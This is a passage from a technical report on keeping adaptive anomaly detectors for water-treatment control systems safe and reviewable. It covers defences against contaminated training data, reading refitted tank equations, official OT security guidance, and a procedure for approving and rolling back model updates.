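- **A lower alarm limit.** It made contamination harder and, below a certain value, impossible. On SWaT they could cut the limit to a quarter of its default without adding false alarms. By the speed-limit formula, a limit four times lower also hides drift only a quarter as fast.
- **Longer input sequences.** A network that processes more readings at once was harder to mislead. F1 on SWaT fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with 10 to 40 readings.
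- **Two detectors in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long, either of which can raise an alarm.** In a small test on synthetic signals, the pair withstood several times as much falsified data as either detector alone.

Limiting the network's output layer to a fixed range adds protection, because retraining then cannot make the network predict a reading outside that range. For LIT101, the engineer could set the range slightly wider than the tank's working levels.

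Nijsse and colleagues tested a check that compares training data with physical relations before the data are used. Ten plants trained one shared detector, each on its own records, and three of them submitted contaminated data. Seven common rules for combining the plants' contributions use only the resulting changes to the model, and four of these rules accepted between 73% and 100% of the fabricated data. The physical check, which examines the data themselves, rejected none of 25 blocks of honest records and removed 78% of the loss in detection caused by recorded attack data (uncertainty range 57% to 97%).

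A single plant can run the same check before each retraining, using the pump couplings and tank balances it already has. The check covers only what the plant's meters measure, and an intruder who knows the relations can submit data that satisfy them. The 78% figure already allows for such an intruder. The plant also has to make sure that the program trains on exactly the rows that passed, since the check gives no protection if the training job reads a different file.

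None of these studies tried a drift that lasts for months, and no public recording of a real plant contains one with a known cause. A plant's engineer can test this by adding a ramp of 0.1, 1 or 10 mm a day to the LIT101 readings in a year of archived records, then running the update program through them at high speed with every defence switched on. The engineer records the gauge error at the point when staff would first have received a message. For T101, that error has to stay far below 350 mm, the error at which the pump runs dry.

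## Keeping an updated model readable and under control

An engineer can check a fixed model once, before it goes live, but an adapting model needs another check each time it changes. Even if an update has not learned a fault as normal behaviour, without a new check the plant relies on a detector that nobody has read.

In *Twenty Years and Counting*, Eggers and Anderson (2023) list the reasons why few AI detectors reach nuclear plants. They call a detector interpretable if staff understand its output well enough to act on it, explainable if staff can find the cause of an alarm, and transparent if staff can tell what it has learned and why. Updates mainly threaten transparency, because staff who understood every alarm last month may not know that the detector now treats a leak as normal.

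### New numbers, new variables or new weights

An update is easiest to review when it changes only the coefficients of a fixed equation. GeCo has at most five numbers per process value, so at most 240 for SWaT's 48 values, and each keeps its meaning after a refit. In the equation for tank T101, the inflow coefficient still converts metered water into millimetres of level, so the engineer only has to ask why it changed.

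A new search can also change which variables the equation uses. While pump P101 runs at its normal 2.0 m³ per hour, the outflow term lowers the predicted level by 0.394 mm a second. A search could therefore replace the flow meter FIT201 with the pump's on/off state and a coefficient of −0.394. The two equations would predict almost equally well, so noise could determine which one GeCo keeps. But the pump-state equation would be wrong as soon as P101 wore out or the backup pump P102 took over. An engineer should accept new variables only if they clearly reduce the error on later data and make physical sense.

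PCA models are harder to compare across updates. A component keeps its meaning if all its loadings change sign, and two components that explain similar amounts of variation can mix after a refit. The loadings may then look completely different even though the model flags the same rows. It is better to compare the two versions' squared prediction errors on the same data.

A neural network's weights have no individual meaning, so an engineer can judge its retraining only by how the network behaves.

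### What a refitted tank equation can reveal

The next table shows what refitting GeCo's published equation for T101 would give after each of several changes, assuming that the change happened alone and the data covered all the tank's normal states.

| Change | Inflow coefficient | Outflow coefficient | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.009 |
| FIT101 reads 5% low | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.009 |
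| FIT201 reads 5% low | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.009 |
| LIT101 shows only 95% of each change in level | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.009 |
| Deposits narrow the tank by 5% | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.009 |
| Tank leaks 0.05 mm per second | 0.192 | 0.197 | −0.041 |
| FIT101 always reads 0.26 m³ per hour too high | 0.192 | 0.197 | −0.041 |
| LIT101 reads 20 mm too high | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.009 |
| P101 moves less water | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.009 |

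If FIT101 reads 5% low, its coefficient rises to 0.192/0.95, or 0.202, as the outflow coefficient did when FIT201 drifted. When both coefficients change by the same factor, the engineer should suspect the level gauge or the tank, since both coefficients depend on them. Deposits in the tank can only raise the coefficients, so a fall in both suggests that the gauge is off or that both flow meters read high. In a round tank of this size, deposits would have to be about 17 mm thick on the wall to reduce the area by 5%, and anyone who opened the tank would see them.

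A falling constant suggests a leak, in this case of about 260 litres an hour. A flow meter that never returns to zero has the same effect, but the engineer can rule it out by reading the meter while the valve is shut.

The update then also serves as a maintenance report. The engineer receives a message such as "FIT101 appears to read 5% low; check the meter" instead of a list of new coefficients. The date of the change is useful too. Eggers and Anderson note that human mistakes during routine calibrations have often left sensors in error, so a coefficient that jumps the day after a calibration is a reason to check the technician's work.

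Small changes in the coefficients are not meaningful. If each one-second residual has a noise of 0.2 mm, a day's data determine the inflow coefficient to within about 0.001, so a rise of 0.010 is clearly distinguishable from noise. This estimate ignores the slower errors of real meters, so it is safer to refit the equation to each day of the approved record and measure how much the coefficients vary between normal days.

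The last two rows show that the balance cannot detect every fault, so a clean report doesn't prove that LIT101 or P101 is healthy.

### When the coefficients mislead

Two changes at once can hide each other. If FIT101 reads 5% low and LIT101 shows only 95% of each change in level, the inflow coefficient stays at 0.192 and the outflow coefficient falls to 0.187. An engineer would find no matching row in the table and might well conclude that FIT201, the only healthy instrument of the three, reads 5% high. The refit gives two flow coefficients, but errors in three instruments and a change in the tank's area can all affect them. Only an independent measurement, such as a portable flow meter or a dip reading before and after filling, can separate these causes.

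Inputs that always move together are another problem. Suppose a tank's valve opens whenever its pump runs, so that the inflow is always 2.5 when the outflow is 2.0 and both are otherwise zero. Any pair of coefficients that gives the correct net rise of 0.086 mm per second will then fit equally well, including 0.192 and 0.197 or 0.212 and 0.222. Noise alone could move a refit from the first pair to the second, and the engineer would see both coefficients rise and go looking for deposits. T101 mostly avoids this problem because its valve and pump respond to different tanks.

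Too little variation has a similar effect. If P101 runs without a break during the refit, the outflow term is constant, and the program cannot separate it from the model's constant term. An outflow coefficient of 0.147 with a constant of −0.091 then fits exactly as well as the original pair, but it looks like a serious leak. The program should therefore refit a coefficient only if the corresponding device has switched on and off often enough, and otherwise keep the old value.

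A real leak may show up only partly in the constant. Water escapes faster through a hole near the bottom when the tank is full, so the loss depends on the level. If the program can also adjust the coefficient on the current level, that coefficient absorbs about half of a 0.05 mm leak. With an average level of 650 mm, it becomes 0.99996, which still prints as 1.0, and the constant falls by only 0.025. Fixing the coefficient at exactly 1 keeps the whole leak in the constant.

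### Showing what changed in an opaque model

An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a neural network by running both on the same data. The most useful result is a list of the moments when only one of them raised an alarm. If the old version flagged an event and the new one did not, someone should explain that event before approving the update.

Another comparison puts the two networks through situations with a known answer. The engineer picks real stretches of data in which the tank was filling, emptying or idle, and records how fast each version expects the level to change. These figures, in millimetres per second, are made up:

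| Situation | Water balance | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, pump off | +0.49 | +0.48 | +0.43 |
| Valve shut, pump on | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Nothing flowing | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The last row shows whether the model has learned to treat a leak as normal, since a tank with no flow should not lose water. The stretches should include both old and recent data, because a network that uses the latest trend as input may predict correctly for an old stretch without a leak and still treat the leak in a new one as normal.

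Plants should also replay past faults, attacks and inserted disturbances through the new version. Software engineers call this regression testing. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) advise it for software patches, because a patch can remove a weakness and still create a greater risk to production or safety. Operational technology covers ICS and other systems that act on the physical world. Passing a short replay test is weak evidence, however, because a new version that catches all of 20 past events could still miss up to 14% of similar future events, at 95% confidence.

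Changes in how much the model relies on each sensor may show what the update altered. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, compare such importance profiles before a drift, during it and after the model has adapted. One of their measures shuffles the values of a single input and counts how often the model's decision changes. For the leading inputs in either profile, they then calculate

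change = average of |new importance − old importance| / the larger of the two

The score runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for a complete replacement. For example, a network for T101 might give FIT101 an importance of 0.40, FIT201 0.35, MV101 0.15 and P101 0.10. If an update lowers FIT201 to 0.14 and raises P101 to 0.31, the score is 0.32. The individual figures show that the network now relies on the pump's state instead of the measured flow, which will cause trouble when P102 takes over.

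In their experiment, the importance profiles stayed similar until the drift, diverged sharply, and settled into a different pattern after the update. But the data described network connections, not a physical process, and the group created the drift by interleaving two parts of a dataset. The method can also miss a learned leak, because the leak adds a constant to the prediction and belongs to no sensor, so the importance profile may not change.

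Limiting what can change in a model makes later comparisons easier. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes work with Carnegie Mellon University on a sparse graph network that trains only on the plant's physical connections. An update can then strengthen or weaken a real pipe connection but cannot add a link between unrelated pumps. Connecting each of SWaT's 51 variables to all the others gives 2,550 directed links, while four links per variable gives 204, which an engineer could check against the piping diagram. KASTEL reports detection comparable to leading methods with fewer parameters, but gives no figures. Allowing only physical connections can also exclude real effects between distant stages, as Koistinen and colleagues found on SWaT, and the remaining weights are still hard to interpret.

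### Nobody has tested understanding after an update

The interviews with engineers about GeCo's alarms used one fixed model, and the survey about ranked device lists involved no updates. Drago and colleagues presented their profiles as a way to increase trust but did not show them to analysts or operators. None of these studies measured whether people still understand a detector after it changes.

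A plant or research group could inexpensively test whether a short note about a model update helps operators predict the detector's alarms. Operators would see a dozen situations on the tank and predict whether the detector would raise an alarm in each. The update would have changed the correct answer in half of them. One group would read the note beforehand, and the other would be told only that an update had taken place. If the two groups scored alike, the note would need rewriting.

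Current explanation methods mainly help developers, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) calls it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology.

### What official guidance asks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that document with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, and published it on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but plants may also apply it to traditional statistical models, which would include PCA. Several of its recommendations bear on updates:

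- Test an AI system outside production first, then on realistic equipment, and only then in the plant.
- Log its inputs and outputs with timestamps, so that staff can trace its decisions later.
- Keep a known good state and know when to restore it from a backup.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.
- Pass a system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process.

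The last item concerns an AI system's advice, such as when to service a generator, but a plant can easily treat a proposed new model the same way. Most plants already have a form and a signature for replacing a pump or changing a setpoint.

CISA tells operators to keep updating models with new plant data to make them more accurate. With these updates, a detector that learns what is normal can come to treat a slow fault as normal. The same document tells operators to validate models in simulation before deployment and to consider data poisoning, so it does not recommend retraining without checks. However, it gives no method for separating drift from a fault.

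It also advises buyers to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off, and to have the vendor report any sign that its AI can give improper advice. A buyer of an adaptive detector should go further and require notice of every model update, a copy of the previous version and the right to refuse the new one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide SP 800-82 revision 3, by Stouffer and colleagues, gives more specific advice on software patches and network sensors. It recommends that plants test patches offline and install them during planned outages. New network sensors should first run in a test or learning mode so that staff can tune them and reduce false alarms. Alert thresholds should reflect the normal behaviour of the process and the time staff need to respond. This advice also suits model updates, except that a detector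 that only reads data does not have to wait for an outage.

NIST is revising the guide. In January 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the institute was considering new guidance on AI, machine learning and behavioural anomaly detection. NIST announced the draft fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) on 21 September, and the comment period ended on 30 November. The main changes listed in the announcement include water and wastewater systems and expanded guidance on network monitoring and detection. The list does not mention AI, although the draft may cover it under those headings.

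Nuclear plants are much stricter. Eggers and Anderson explain that a detector on a US plant's control network counts as plant equipment, so it falls under strict engineering processes. If it could affect a safety-related system, it needs extensive documentation and review, and any approval from the regulator may take years. The UK's Sizewell B plant has used online monitoring of its instruments with regulatory approval since 2005, but the US regulator did not accept the same method for setting calibration intervals until 2021.

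Eggers and Anderson do not say what happens when an approved model changes. A retrained network could reasonably need the same requalification as a detector moved to a new process, and monthly retraining hardly fits with reviews that take years. The practical choice is to keep the model near the reactor fixed and run any adaptive detector on the business network, using historian data. Eggers and Anderson say that company procedures apply there and that approval is simpler and faster.

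### From proposed change to rollback

None of these documents sets out a complete procedure for updating a detector, but their advice fits into six steps:

1. The program fits the new model in a separate copy, using data that has passed the contamination checks, and leaves the live detector alone.
2. It writes a summary of the change in plant units.
3. An engineer who knows the process checks the likely cause on site and approves or rejects the change.
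4. The new version runs beside the old one. Only the old version raises alarms, while the program logs the alarms that the new one would have raised.
5. The plant records the version, its data, its approver and the reason for it.
6. If the new version performs badly, staff restore the old one.

The summary is the most important part, because few operators could say what a change from 0.192 to 0.202 means for their alarms. For the inflow meter on T101, it might look like this:

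| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Inflow coefficient for T101 rises from 0.192 to 0.202 |
| Effect on predictions | When FIT101 shows 2.38 m³ per hour, the detector expects the level to rise 0.02 mm a second faster than before |
| Alarms that will stop | Mismatches of about 17 mm in a 12-minute fill |
| Likely cause | FIT101 reads 5% low |
| Check on site | Portable meter showed 2.5 when FIT101 showed 2.38 |
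| Reverse when | A technician recalibrates FIT101 |

The row listing the alarms that will stop matters most to an engineer deciding whether to sign off on the update. If that row describes water being lost while nothing is flowing, the engineer should reject the update and send someone to look for a leak.

The trial should continue until the plant has been through all its main operating modes. Staff can shorten the wait by switching to P102 for a few cycles. During the trial, the engineer reviews only the cases where the two versions disagree.

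Each saved version has to contain the model, the normal reference, the alarm limits, the scaling of each sensor and the list of excluded variables. Restoring the old model with the new reference would create an untested combination. The program should also reset its running sums after any switch, or errors that built up under one version could trigger an alarm under the other.

The right version to restore is sometimes older than the newest good one. When a technician recalibrates FIT101, the old coefficient of 0.192 becomes correct again. If 0.202 is kept, the detector overpredicts the level rise by 0.025 mm per second while the valve is open, or 18 mm over a 12-minute fill, and raises a false alarm. The version record should therefore include the calibration date of each instrument that the change depends on.

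After an incident, investigators can also use version records to find out which model was live when the detector missed something. The records protect against tampering too. Eggers and Anderson warn that attackers can manipulate the models, and an intruder who can replace the model file doesn't need to contaminate data for months. A plant should keep the approved versions offline and check regularly that the live file matches the approved one.

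### Automatic, approved or scheduled updates

How often a person has to check an update depends on how many changes the program proposes. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of SWaT's 48 equations every week would need 208 hours a year, and would probably start approving updates without reading them. The next table compares this weekly review with two other policies. In one, the engineer checks equations that change by more than their normal variation, assumed to be about five a month at 30 minutes each. In the other, the engineer reviews all 48 twice a year, at an assumed 15 minutes each.

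| Policy | Engineer's time a year | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a log | A few hours | The detector learns a slow fault or attack before anyone reads the log |
| Approval of each large change | About 30 hours | False alarms continue until somebody decides, and busy staff approve too readily |
| Scheduled, twice a year | About 24 hours | The model can be up to six months out of date, and several changes arrive together |

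Asking people for labels only after a detected change can save a great deal of work, but it can also lower accuracy. In the experiment by Drago and colleagues, detectors that learned from every record needed labels for all of them. Requesting labels only after drift was detected reduced the share of records that needed them to 5.4%. Accuracy fell from 0.989 to 0.966 with one type of model and from 0.978 to 0.933 with the other.

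The policies can also be combined according to how easy each change is to understand. Noise levels and alarm limits can update automatically if their total movement is capped. Coefficients should wait for approval, because a change in one may be a sign of a fault. New variables and retrained networks need the longest review, so they are best scheduled once or twice a year, after the regular calibrations, when the engineer can trust the instruments.

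Small utilities may have nobody to review model updates. Wolsing and colleagues point out that the European Union's NIS-2 rules require intrusion detection even at relatively small businesses. A utility with one engineer would do better with a dozen fixed rules and a yearly review than with an adaptive network whose updates nobody checks. Stouffer and colleagues encourage sites of the same organisation to review each other's security, and neighbouring utilities could do the same for proposed updates. Their engineers would not know the local pumps, but they would notice if an updated model treated a tank losing water with its valve shut as normal.
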